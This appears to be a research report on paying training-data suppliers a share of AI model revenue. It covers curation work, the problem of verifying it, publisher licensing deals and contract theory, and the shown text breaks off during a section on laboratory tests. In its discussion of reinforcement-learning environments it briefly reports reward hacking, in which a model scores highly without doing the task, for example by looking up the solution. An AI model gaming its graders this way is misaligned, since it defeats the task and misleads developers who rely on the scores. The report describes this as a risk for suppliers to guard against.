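# Revenue-sharing contracts between training-data suppliers and AI developers: incentives for safe data curation when quality cannot be verified

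## Training-data suppliers, curation work and what can be verified

AI developers buy much of the data they train their models on. News publishers license their archives, specialist firms hire doctors and lawyers to write example answers, and startups build simulated offices where AI systems practise clerical work. How carefully these suppliers choose, check and clean what they sell affects the model's capabilities and safety. Developers mostly pay by the item, by the hour or by a flat fee. Under a revenue-sharing contract, they would instead pay the supplier a fraction of the model's revenue. The idea is that a supplier with a stake in the model will take more care over the data. Most of the theory on such contracts comes from other trades, such as retailing, franchising and farming, so applying it to training data requires caution.

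The *supplier* is the firm or person that provides training data. The *developer* trains a model on the data and sells access to the model. *Curation effort* is the supplier's costly work of selecting, checking, labelling, documenting and filtering the data.

### Who supplies what

Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, developers adjust its behaviour with demonstrations, ratings and practice tasks. Many now add a smaller "midtraining" stage in between. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe in *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) that the value of pretraining data depends mainly on its volume, while buyers of post-training data pay a premium for small, carefully curated sets.

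Publishers and archives sell existing material, such as newspaper back issues, textbooks, stock photographs and forum posts, mainly for pretraining. Any checking of this material happened earlier, for other readers.

Labelling and expert-data firms, such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, produce new material, mostly for post-training. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature, describes the work of a Mercor contractor under the pseudonym Katya. She and several hundred others wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote the ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya which company's model she was training or what the project was for, which must make it hard for a worker to judge which mistakes would matter.

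Another group of firms makes environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and is adjusted to favour whatever scored well. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this trade for the research group Epoch AI. A typical product is a working imitation of a spreadsheet program, with tasks for the model and a grader, usually automatic, that scores each attempt. The older labelling firms now sell environments too.

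Data brokers and other intermediaries gather, process and resell data that others made. The AI company Reflection took the web text for its Beam model partly from third-party crawlers and partly from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). These supply chains are hard to see from outside. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted links between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, but they warn that private deals are missing.

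### Curation, step by step

**Selection** comes early and discards the most data. Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages, which came to 111 trillion tokens after it removed exact copies and set aside text in other languages. Removing near-copies cut this to 53 trillion, rules on features such as document length cut it to 19.5 trillion, and trained quality classifiers cut it to 9.7 trillion, under a tenth of the 111 trillion. The main costs are computing and the experiments that show whether a filter helps. Reflection trained a series of small models to test each change. Selection affects what a model knows and how much computing it needs to learn it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents an open model, sorts its web text into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers so that it can draw more heavily on some of the 480 bins than on others.

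Quality is hard to score, though. Reflection tested two widely used open-source quality classifiers on a small set of documents that its staff had labelled good or bad. They scored 0.65 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Reflection also found that a standard set of filtering rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in the mathematics, code and science pages it chose to keep. The value of selection may also depend on the compute budget. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports experiments in which filtering mattered less as computing power increased, but its projections of the compute needed for raw Common Crawl to beat the filtered versions run up to about 10^30 operations. Beam's pretraining took roughly 3 × 10^24, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. That is about 300,000 times less than the highest projection, so selection is still worthwhile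 at Beam's scale.

**Removing duplicates** takes few resources by comparison. In *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a study of a small language model for manufacturing text, deduplication used about 2,600 watt-hours of energy and let the model reach the same performance in 35% fewer training steps, a net saving of about 33%. Models are also prone to recite text that recurs many times in training, so deduplication can affect whether private or copyrighted passages leak out.

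Labelling takes experts' time. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which averages over $130 each. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese trade-press account of the data business, describes some tasks that need a scoring sheet with forty or fifty separate conditions, and a few that need more than a hundred. Labels define a good answer for the model, so they affect its accuracy, its tone, and when it refuses a request or expresses doubt.

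Checking labels means paying for much of the labelling time again. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of AI systems that judge how well other AI systems operate a computer, three annotators independently labelled every item and wrote down their reasons, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours. Makers of training environments also worry about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution. One founder told Barber and Denain that guarding against this takes "many many iterations". If the safeguards fail, training rewards the model for cheating. Even well-known task sets can be faulty. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and that an audit of 138 of the problems found substantive faults in 59.4%.

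**Filtering hazardous or malicious material** covers text that would teach a model something dangerous and text planted to corrupt it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tried to keep knowledge useful for biological weapons out of a model, and limited costs by filtering in stages. A simple keyword list let about 92% of pretraining documents through without further review, and only the rest went to a slower classifier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but notes difficulties including high costs, filtering errors and damage to the rest of the dataset. Whether a passage is harmful can depend on context. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that filtering can also target a model's inclinations, for instance by reducing the number of stories about AI systems that turn on people.

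**Recording origin** means noting where each item came from, who made it and under what licence. Reflection ran licence detectors over its source code and dropped files with restrictive terms. Where identical files appeared in several repositories, it preferred the copy from the more popular one, which is a reasonable rule of thumb, although popularity is poor evidence of authorship. Recording origin is harder for AI-generated text, which cannot be traced to a source. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem. Good records are most useful after training, when a source turns out to be stolen or tainted and the developer has to find everything that came from it.

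Reflection itself did nearly all the work on its web text, after delivery. A developer can handle selection, deduplication and much of the filtering because these steps need only the files and some computing power. It cannot as easily redo a lawyer's review or reconstruct where a document came from. The supplier's effort therefore matters most in labelling, checking and keeping records of origin.

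### Capability quality and safety quality

*Capability quality* is the degree to which data make a model better at tasks, and *safety quality* is the degree to which they keep it from causing harm, through what it knows or how it tends to act. In the pretraining corpus of *Deep Ignorance*, a clear, accurate scientific paper on how a dangerous virus spreads would have high capability quality, because training on it helps a model answer more biology questions correctly, but low safety quality for a developer that wants its model to be useless to a would-be bioterrorist.

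Capability and safety often improve together, and a broken grader that rewards cheating harms both. But the *Deep Ignorance* filter was explicitly designed to reduce a model's dangerous knowledge while leaving its general knowledge about the same. If such a filter works as intended, a model will score nearly the same on an ordinary knowledge exam whether or not the supplier ran it. A developer that tests only for capability would not notice if the supplier had skipped it.

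### Observable and verifiable

Suppose a supplier sells 1,000 answers to legal questions and promises that two lawyers checked each one, but only one lawyer did. At half an hour per check and $400 an hour, skipping the second check saves the supplier $200,000.

The developer pays its own lawyer $10,000 to review 50 of the answers, and the lawyer finds four errors. Suppose one check leaves errors in 10% of answers and two checks leave errors in 4%. The developer should then expect about five errors in the sample if the supplier skipped the second check and two if it did both. Four errors suggest that the supplier skipped it, but a supplier that did both checks would still show four or more errors in about one such sample in seven. Reviewing all 1,000 answers would settle the error rate, but it would cost $200,000, and the developer would then have paid for the second check itself.

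Now suppose a former contractor tells the developer in private that nobody did second reviews. For practical purposes, the developer knows. Economists call a fact *observable* when the other party to the contract can see it, and *verifiable* when a party can prove it to a court or arbitrator, so that payment can depend on it. If the contractor will not testify and the supplier produces a spreadsheet with two names beside every answer, the missing review is observable but not verifiable, so a clause that docks the fee for it is worth little.

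Even an honest supplier may be tempted to skip a second check, because it bears the whole $200,000 cost while most of the benefit goes to the developer and the people who use the model. This temptation to save on effort that the other party cannot observe or enforce is called *moral hazard*.

Better documentation is only a partial safeguard. *OSReward* required annotators to write out their reasoning, which leaves a record, but a language model can now write plausible reasoning too. One researcher asked Barber and Denain about contractors, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" Huxiu relays unconfirmed reports of experts who lend their names to machine-generated data.

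A dispute over Scale AI resembles the two-lawyer example. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* relays an investigation by the magazine Inc. into a Scale programme to supply expert work for Google's AI systems between March 2023 and April 2024. Former contractors said that nobody checked whether contributors held the degrees clients required, and that people who submitted gibberish or chatbot output often got paid. Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The accusation rests on internal documents and unnamed former workers, so it proves little about what Google received, but it does show that much of the relevant evidence stays inside the supplier's systems.

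Data are even harder for a buyer to verify before a sale. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a "verification paradox" in which a buyer cannot judge data without examining them, but examining them makes it possible to copy them. They add that inspecting a file cannot confirm its legal status, such as whether the people in it gave consent. Brokers earn part of their income by acting as gatekeepers where buyers cannot verify data themselves.

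After the sale, developers have a remedy that doesn't require going to court or proving to anyone else that the data are bad. Huxiu describes Chinese model companies that train with and without a purchased dataset, compare the results, and blacklist the supplier if the data turn out to be very poor.

### From effort to payment

A revenue-sharing contract ties the supplier's pay to its work through a chain. The supplier chooses a level of curation effort *e*, at a cost *c(e)*. The effort changes the data, and the data change how the model behaves. That behaviour brings in revenue *R* from customers and may also cause harm *H* to other people. The developer then pays the supplier a share *s* of the revenue, often on top of a fixed fee *F*. Leaving out the developer's other costs, the two profits are:

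- supplier: *F* + *sR* − *c(e)*
- developer: (1 − *s*)*R* − *F*

*H* appears in neither line. Harm to outsiders that does not enter the parties' profits is an *externality*. It affects this contract only to the extent that it drives customers away or a party has to pay damages.

The link between a supplier's curation and revenue also runs through a model trained on data from many suppliers. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, compare such a model to a blended soup, in which the effect of each ingredient is hard to isolate. They add that a developer may be unable to reverse an upstream choice. Revenue can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to one supplier's diligence, and a lapse by that supplier may be hard to trace and to undo.

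Suppose a court can verify the files delivered and the revenue earned, but not the supplier's effort. Will a profit-seeking supplier spend more on curation when *s* is above zero than it would for a flat price? And how much of the extra spending will go to steps that lower *H* rather than steps that only raise *R*?

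## How AI developers pay for data

Most suppliers earn the same amount whether the model that uses their data succeeds or fails commercially. In the notation of the previous section, *s* is zero, and the supplier receives a fixed fee *F* or a price per hour, per item or per use. A few schemes share revenue, but they mostly pay publishers, and mostly for something other than training.

A developer can use a newspaper article in two ways. It can train a model on the article, which changes the model slightly and mixes the article's influence with that of everything else in the dataset. It can also have its chatbot look the article up when a user asks a question and base the answer on it, which is called *retrieval* or *grounding*. Grounding does not change the model, and the system can record which page it used. Paying for grounding may encourage a publisher to check its facts, and those facts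 may later end up in a training set. But it gives nobody a reason to do work that only matters in training, such as removing duplicates or filtering out hazardous text.

### Flat fees, hourly rates and pay per use

The best-known publisher deals are flat fees. In 2024 News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, agreed to license its content to OpenAI for $250 million over five years. Rob Kelly, who keeps a list of 99 such deals, argues in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that this money is close to pure profit, since the articles already exist. For the same reason, the fee buys little new curation. News Corp's journalists checked the articles for readers, and OpenAI pays the $50 million a year whether or not anyone prepares the archive for AI training. News Corp has since signed a second deal with Meta, worth up to $50 million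 a year (Tobitt, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, 2026).

Google has mostly avoided lump sums of that size. It does pay for what Erickson calls specialised, non-public content, including creative and educational material (*Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*). A Google policy paper quoted by Press Gazette describes such deals as "most likely to be sustainable for developers". That seems plausible, because developers cannot scrape content that is not on the web.

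Labelling firms charge by the hour or by the finished item. The rates mentioned earlier, such as $400 an hour for lawyers, are what the workers get, and the firm adds its margin when it bills the developer. The billing method affects the firm's incentive to skip work. The supplier that promised two lawyers' checks on each of 1,000 legal answers, at $200 per check, would keep $200 for every second check it skipped if the developer paid a fixed price per answer. If the developer paid by the hour, a supplier that skipped checks and reported its hours honestly would bill less, so it could gain only by charging for work that nobody did or by prolonging the work. Hourly billing therefore removes one reason to cut corners, but the developer has to trust the supplier's timesheets.

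Pay per use is newer. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, signed a usage-based deal in 2026 that covers Amazon's Nova model and its Alexa assistant, Tobitt reports. Websites can also post a price list for AI companies through Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that a group of publishers and technology firms launched in September 2025. Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* lists options including a subscription, a charge per crawl and a charge per inference. An AI company pays the per-crawl charge each time its software fetches a page, and the per-inference charge only when the content helps to generate a response. The network company Cloudflare has also tested a per-crawl system, according to Datamation's *Publishers Launch Payment System to Make AI Companies Pay for Content*.

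A per-crawl charge rewards a site for having many pages that crawlers will fetch, whatever their quality. A per-inference charge at least requires a page to be useful enough for the system to draw on. Neither charge depends on how much the developer earns.

The market has also moved away from training. By Kelly's count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but it is now the main focus of roughly 40 to 50 percent of deals.

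### Seventy-three public deals

The most systematic look at these contracts is *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026), which collects 73 publicly reported deals from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 26 cover news, 16 images, 15 academic material and 14 user-generated content such as forum posts. OpenAI is the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals.

Only 16 of the deals have a public price. Fifteen of these prices add up to $677.3 million, and the other is $2,500 per book. The total is best read as a rough floor. It uses the low end of each reported range, and it includes all five years of News Corp's contract but only one year of Google's $60 million annual payments to Reddit. The News Corp contract makes up 37% of the total. Jia and colleagues also warn that many contracts are confidential and that their sample leans towards large, English-language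 and American ones.

Six of the 73 deals share revenue with the people who made the data. These deals involve Adobe, the voice company ElevenLabs, the music generator Mubert, the search company Perplexity, the publisher HarperCollins and the startup ProRata. Jia and colleagues note that Reddit, by contrast, had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and passed none of it to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

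Even six is a generous count, because "revenue share" here means that creators get part of the money from a deal, not that the supplier gets part of what the model earns. The HarperCollins deal pays an author $2,500 per book however well the model sells, so in this report's terms *s* is still zero. The count could also miss some deals, since 57 have no public price and some of those may include a variable payment that neither side has mentioned.

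Jia and colleagues argue that a one-off payment leaves the originator with no financial stake in data quality, keeping consent records up to date or policing misuse. They suggest that developers could add a percentage of later revenue to the upfront price. This report examines that hypothesis, which their study doesn't test. They did not compare the quality of the data delivered under the two kinds of contract, and doing so would have been very difficult with six revenue-sharing deals, most of them on undisclosed terms.

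### How the revenue shares work out a payment

A scheme that shares revenue among many suppliers must specify the percentage to be shared, the revenue it applies to, and how to divide the resulting pool. The table gives the terms that the organisations have announced or described to reporters.

| Scheme | Percentage to suppliers | Revenue base | How suppliers split it | Pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
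| Google's AI contribution pilot | None announced | None announced | Google's judgement of each contribution | Answers |
| Internet Licensing Collective with Yahoo | Undisclosed, rises with revenue | "Demand-side revenue" | Amount and type of use, and whether the answer gives credit | Answers |
| Perplexity's Comet Plus | 80% | Subscriptions | Visits, citations and use by AI agents | Answers and browsing |
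| ProRata | 50% | Revenue from its answer service | Estimated contribution to each answer | Answers |
| GEMA's AI licence | 30% | Net income from generating music | GEMA's distribution rules | Training and generated music |
| STIM's AI licence | Licence fees plus a share | Licensee's revenue | Software that traces outputs to songs | Training and generated music |

**Google** may not belong in the table, because its scheme is closer to a discretionary bonus than to a revenue share. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes a pilot that pays publishers when their content "significantly" contributes to a response in Gemini or in the AI features of Google Search. Participating publishers see a monthly earnings figure on their dashboard, with no explanation of how Google calculated it. Google has published neither a percentage nor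 a revenue base. As described, the pilot covers only grounding.

About 100 publishers take part in Google's pilot and receive around 0.1% of advertising revenue, according to a report by The Information cited in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026). The wording suggests that this means the publishers' own advertising revenue, not Google's, in which case a site with $10 million in advertising sales would collect about $10,000. Payouts vary widely between sites, according to *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *Google AI Pilot Pays Some Sites Under 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Southern, 2026) reports that some participants cannot tell how Google calculates their payments. If one of these publishers did more fact-checking and its payment rose, it would not know whether the two were connected.

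**The Internet Licensing Collective** (ILC) is the clearest attempt to charge AI developers an actual percentage of revenue. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the ILC, the new name of the nonprofit behind the RSL standard, launched in November 2026 with more than 3,000 media brands and other content owners. Its first paying customer was Yahoo Scout, an AI search tool. Yahoo pays one blanket fee for all the collective's content. The fee depends on what co-founder Doug Leeds calls "demand-side revenue", and the percentage rises as that revenue grows so that new companies can afford to join. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Leeds would not disclose how much Yahoo is paying. It also cites an estimate by the analytics firm Mather Economics that collective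 licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, but that estimate comes from an economic model and can't be used to infer Yahoo's rate.

The collective then divides the pool according to how much of the content the product uses and whether the answer credits the publisher (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). An article that the system consults to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results that it displays and credits to the Associated Press.

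Suppose, for illustration, that Scout earns $50 million a year and the collective gets 10%, a pool of $5 million. A publisher that accounts for 1% of the weighted use gets $50,000. If it improves its work enough to raise Scout's revenue by 1%, the pool grows by $50,000, of which the publisher gets $500. If it instead doubles how often Scout uses its pages, its payment rises to about $99,000, and nearly all of the increase comes out of other members' payments. The money a publisher can influence therefore depends mostly on the allocation rule and very little on *s*. Accurate publishers will do well under such a rule if Scout picks its sources carefully, but if Scout favours pages that are short, recent and easy to quote, publishers will write those.

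The published terms do not refer directly to curation. *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, the RSL Collective's evidence to the UK Parliament, compares the standard with its rivals and answers "No" under authenticity, meaning RSL does not check whether content is genuine or has been altered. It also says that a site can set separate terms for training and for AI summaries, so a training licence with a revenue share is possible in principle, but the Yahoo deal is for use in Scout's answers.

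Yahoo, the collective's first customer, also helped to develop the RSL standard and is one of the publishers the collective represents, so some of what it pays may come back to it. A deal with a large developer that owns no news sites would be better evidence of how much AI developers are willing to pay.

A publisher can join the collective one month and leave the next, and can still make its own deals, as the collective's head of partnerships told Veseling (2026) in *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news*. That works for grounding, because the search tool can stop consulting a site the day it leaves, but it would work badly for training, because a model keeps what it learned from a departed member's articles.

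**Perplexity and ProRata** advertise much higher percentages. Perplexity's first publisher programme, in 2024, promised participants a share of the advertising revenue from answers that cited them. In August 2025 it announced Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription, with 80% of the revenue for publishers and an initial pool of $42.5 million. Publishers earn money when people visit their pages, answers cite them or an AI agent uses their content to carry out a task. ProRata promises sources half of the revenue from its answer service and estimates how much each one contributed to each answer.

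Even a high share of revenue pays publishers little if the business is small. At $4 per subscriber per month, Comet Plus would need just over a million subscribers to pay out the $50 million a year that News Corp alone gets from OpenAI. Kelly said in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, ProRata's publishers had not been paid yet.

**The music societies** come closer to the contract this report is about, because their licences cover training. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, presented a licence in September 2024 that would give it 30% of the net income a company makes from generating music, and a further claim when someone later uses that music, for instance in a shop. STIM, its Swedish counterpart, launched a licence in September 2025 that combines fees with a share of revenue and requires the use of software that traces generated music back to the songs behind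 it. If the tracing works, a songwriter's income from the licence depends on how much the model draws on their songs. That would reward composing, but neither licence, as announced, pays more for accurate metadata, clean recordings or weeding out songs uploaded without permission.

Text has no equivalent in wide use, but Zhang (2023), in *Should ChatGPT and Bard Share Revenue with Their Data Providers*, proposed paying each provider according to how closely users' prompts matched the topics and wording of its data. Zhang took inspiration from Google's AdSense, which pays website owners when visitors click on ads on their sites. Unlike an ad click, which happens on one identifiable website, a prompt about tax law could match the data of ten thousand providers. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) instead proposes a collective payment for training under EU law, arguing that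 individual licences only connect the largest developers with the largest rightholders.

### Who gets a share

The evidence broadly supports the expectation that AI developers share revenue with content owners and pay curation firms by volume. However, 67 of the 73 deals include no publicly known revenue share, so most content owners don't appear to get one either. The sample also provides little evidence about curation firms, because it includes none of the large labelling companies. Reporters and workers describe labelling firms being paid hourly rates and prices per task. No known contract gives a labelling firm a percentage of a model's revenue, but these contracts are private, so one may exist.

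Revenue sharing is rare for good reasons. Publishers own copyrights and can threaten to sue while the courts are still deciding what the law allows, but a labelling firm usually hands over its work with all rights attached. A labelling firm also has to pay its contractors long before a model trained on their answers earns any money. Mercor's contractors cost it more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. A firm that took a revenue share instead of a fee would have to borrow the money for its payroll or find it elsewhere.

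Meta's investment of about $14 billion in the labelling firm Scale AI in 2025 gives Meta a stake in its supplier's profits, but Scale still earns nothing extra when a Meta model sells well. Jia and colleagues mention that some blockchain-based data marketplaces pay contributors in tokens, but a token's price normally depends on how well the marketplace does and may have little to do with any particular model.

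The closest thing to a counterexample is in images and voices. Adobe trains its Firefly image generator on pictures from its stock library and pays the contributors a bonus. The first bonus, in 2023, depended on how many of a contributor's images Adobe had approved and how many licences those images had sold. An image therefore had to pass a review before it counted, and customers' choices served as a measure of quality. But Adobe did the reviewing and set the size of the bonus.

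ElevenLabs pays people who record their voices for its library when customers generate speech with them. Like a labelling firm's answers, these recordings are made for the purpose, and a careless one full of background noise will attract few customers and earn the speaker little. Pay can reward care in this way because each voice is a separate product with one supplier. A lawyer's thousand answers are no longer a separate product once a developer has trained a chatbot on them along with other data. The royalty also doesn't depend on what the speech is used for, so a fraudster who pays to generate calls in a trustworthy voice adds to the speaker's earnings just as an audiobook publisher does, at least until ElevenLabs notices.

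## How revenue sharing coordinates a supply chain

The best-known theory of revenue sharing is about how much a firm buys from its supplier and takes the quality of the goods as given. Developers buy much of their labelled data at a price per unit. If the supplier sets that price above its costs, the developer buys too little, and the two firms together earn less than they could. Giving the supplier a share of the developer's revenue can fix this if the supplier also cuts its unit price.

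### Double marginalisation

Suppose a labelling firm sells expert-written answers in large batches that cost $4 million each to make. With *q* batches, the developer's model earns an extra 20*q* − *q*² million dollars, so each further batch adds less than the one before. The developer has no costs of its own for using the data. All amounts below are in millions of dollars.

A company that owned both firms would keep making batches until the revenue from another batch no longer exceeded its cost. Another batch adds revenue of 20 − 2*q*, which falls to the batch's cost of 4 at *q* = 8. Revenue is then 96, costs are 32 and profit is 64.

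Separate firms earn less in total. At a price of *w* per batch, the developer buys until 20 − 2*q* equals *w*, which gives (20 − *w*)/2 batches. The supplier can anticipate this, so it sets *w* = 12 to maximize its profit of (*w* − 4)(20 − *w*)/2. The developer then buys only 4 batches, the supplier earns 32, the developer earns 16, and joint profit is 48. A fifth batch would cost 4 to make and bring in 11, but the developer doesn't buy it because it would have to pay 12.

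Economists call this *double marginalisation*, because the supplier adds a margin to its cost and the developer then adds its own margin to the supplier's price. *Contracting in Supply Chains* (Katok and Wu, 2009) credits the idea to a 1950 paper by Spengler. The problem matters only if the supplier has some power over its price. If a dozen labelling firms sold interchangeable answers, competition would push the price down towards 4 and little of the problem would remain.

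### The coordinating contract

A contract *coordinates* a supply chain if the choices that maximise each firm's own profit also maximise the two firms' joint profit. *Supply Chain Coordination with Revenue-Sharing Contracts* (Cachon and Lariviere, 2005) proves that a revenue share can do this for a supplier and a retailer. Cachon and Lariviere had video shops in mind, but their model fits other links in a supply chain. In this report, the developer takes the retailer's place.

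Let *c_s* be the supplier's cost per unit, *c_r* the developer's own cost per unit, and *c* their sum. (These are costs of quantity, separate from the cost of curation effort, *c(e)*.) The developer pays *w* per unit plus the share *s* of its revenue *R(q)*. The profits are:

- developer: (1 − *s*)*R(q)* − (*c_r* + *w*)*q*
- supplier: *sR(q)* − (*c_s* − *w*)*q*
- joint: *R(q)* − *cq*

Now set the unit price at *w* = (1 − *s*)*c* − *c_r*. The developer's total cost per unit, *c_r* + *w*, becomes (1 − *s*)*c*, and its profit becomes

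(1 − *s*)*R(q)* − (1 − *s*)*cq* = (1 − *s*)[*R(q)* − *cq*].

The expression in square brackets is the two firms' joint profit. The developer gets the fraction 1 − *s* of it at every quantity and the supplier gets the remaining *s*, so the quantity that maximizes the developer's profit also maximizes joint profit.

The price cut is essential. If the supplier in the example took 40% of revenue and still charged 12 per batch, the developer would keep at most 12 of the revenue from its first batch, which would only cover the price, so it would buy nothing. With *s* = 0.4, the formula gives *w* = 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and the developer buys 8 batches.

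| Contract | Batches | Developer's profit | Supplier's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit price of 12 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| 40% share, unit price of 2.4 | 8 | 38.4 | 25.6 | 64 |
| 60% share, unit price of 1.6 | 8 | 25.6 | 38.4 | 64 |
| Unit price of 4, fixed fee of 38.4 | 8 | 25.6 | 38.4 | 64 |

The 40% contract raises joint profit by a third but leaves the supplier with 25.6, less than the 32 it earned from the plain price, so a supplier that could insist on the plain price would refuse the contract. Both firms gain only if *s* is between 0.5 and 0.75. The theorem does not determine the value within that range, which the firms settle by bargaining.

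The formula for *w* doesn't involve the revenue function. The two firms have to know their unit costs, but they can agree on coordinating terms without agreeing on how much the model will earn, which helps before the model is trained. The result also holds when demand is random, as long as both firms care only about average profit, and when the developer sets the price its customers pay.

Those costs are a problem for AI because the formula gives a negative unit price whenever 1 − *s* is smaller than *c_r*/*c*. This happens when the developer bears most of the cost and the supplier still wants a sizeable share. Suppose a batch costs the supplier 4 to make and the developer 36 to use, mostly for computing. Any share above 10% then requires a negative price. At 20%, the supplier would have to pay the developer 4 to take the batch, which a labelling firm with a payroll to meet is unlikely to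 accept.

The developer also buys 8 batches under a simpler contract, shown in the last row of the table, in which the supplier sells at cost and collects its profit as a fixed fee. So a revenue share isn't needed to get the quantity right when there is one supplier and one developer.

Revenue sharing's advantages appear when a supplier has several customers. One revenue-sharing contract can coordinate many developers with different revenues, provided they have the same unit costs and don't compete with each other. A single fixed fee can be no higher than the least profitable developer will pay. Dana and Spier (2001), in *Revenue Sharing and Vertical Control in the Video Rental Industry*, find that under perfect competition between retailers, sharing also beats a fixed fee plus a unit price, because it softens price competition without distorting how much stock they buy. But Cachon and Lariviere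 show that revenue sharing generally fails to coordinate a few rivals that each choose both a price and a quantity. A retailer that cuts its price ignores the sales its rivals lose, and changing *s* doesn't correct this. The leading AI developers look much more like these few rivals than perfect competitors.

### Data that already exist

A newspaper archive costs almost nothing to copy, and under a flat fee the developer pays nothing extra for using more of it, so a deal like News Corp's with OpenAI already avoids double marginalisation. A revenue share might make things worse. When *c_s* is zero, the formula gives *w* = −*s* × *c_r*, so a publisher taking 10% of revenue would also have to cover 10% of the developer's unit costs. Otherwise, the developer bears all of those costs but keeps only part of the revenue, and it sets its prices as if its costs were higher.

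*The Cost of an Inefficient Vertical Contract* (Luco and Marshall, 2024) studies a case of this in yogurt. General Mills made and sold Yoplait in the United States and paid the brand's French owner a royalty on revenue, which Luco and Marshall estimate at about 3–5%, although licensing the brand cost the owner nothing extra per pot sold. After General Mills bought control of the brand in 2011 and the royalty ended, Yoplait's prices fell by 1.8–3% relative to rival products. In their model, ending the royalty raised General Mills' profits by 9.3–15.7%, though part of that gain may be royalty money it no longer paid to an outside owner. Even so, the fall in relative prices suggests that a small share of revenue can distort a large business.

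The harder problem with an existing archive is getting someone to clean and document it. The theorem doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that all units are equally good and that the supplier makes no decisions about quality.

With newly made data, some curation can be bought by quantity. For example, if a labelling firm sells second checks by lawyers as a separate item at a marked-up price, double marginalisation leads the developer to order too few of them. A coordinating contract would lead the developer to order more checks, but it would not ensure that the lawyers read the answers.

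### Video rental

In the 1990s an American video shop typically paid about $65 for a tape and charged about $3 per rental, so it needed 22 rentals to cover the price. Demand for a new film peaked for a few weeks and then dropped. Shops bought too few copies to meet the peak, and Blockbuster's customers complained that new films were never in stock.

In 1998 Blockbuster agreed to pay film studios a share of its rental income, probably 30–45%, and the price per tape fell to $8. If Blockbuster kept half the income, a tape would pay for itself after about six rentals. Cachon and Lariviere think $8 was plausibly below the studios' cost per tape, as the theorem requires. Blockbuster's share of the rental market rose from 24% in 1997 to 40% in 2002. This increase overstates the contract's benefit to the industry, since Blockbuster may have taken much of it from rival shops. Cachon told Knowledge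 at Wharton that Blockbuster also advertised heavily that new films were "Guaranteed to be There".

*Vertical contracts in the video rental industry* (Mortimer, 2008) provides better evidence, using data on 246 films and 6,137 shops from 1998 to mid-2000. Mortimer estimates that revenue sharing raised the profits of both studios and shops by 10% on popular films, and sometimes by more on less popular ones. Consumers also gained. The estimates come from a statistical model of how shops choose contracts and stock, not an experiment, but they separate the contract's effect from that of Blockbuster's advertising.

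*The Effects of Capacity on Sales Under Alternative Vertical Contracts* (Ioannou, Mortimer and Mortimer, 2008) comes closest to showing double marginalisation directly. Under the old contracts, which cost shops about $44 per tape after rebates, one more copy of a film would have brought in another 10 to 18 rentals. Shops left a lot of demand unmet because another tape was barely worth its price to them. Under revenue sharing, with an upfront price of about $7, one more copy would have added between 0 and 4.9 rentals.

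The near-zero figures suggest that some shops may have held more tapes than was good for them. Shops bought more partly because studios set minimum purchases, as well as because of the revenue share and the low price. The *Revenue Sharing Agreement* (1997) between Blockbuster and Buena Vista Home Entertainment, Disney's video arm, set a minimum number of copies per film for each store. It also required Blockbuster to advertise the films, keep every unrented copy on display, and make "good faith commercially reasonable efforts to maximize Rental Revenue". Disney evidently didn't expect revenue sharing alone to produce all of this. It could write most of these duties into the contract because an inspector could check them, for example by counting the tapes on a shelf.

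### Laboratory tests

The theorem assumes that people can find the best terms and are willing to offer them. Katok and Wu tested this assumption with 200 people, mostly undergraduates, who played a supplier or a retailer for 100 rounds under each of two contracts. A computer always played the other side, which removed any motive to be fair or to retaliate. The product cost 3 to make and sold for 12. In one version, demand was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. The two firms together would earn the most on average from an order of 75 units, but a supplier charging its most profitable plain price would get an order of only 37.5.

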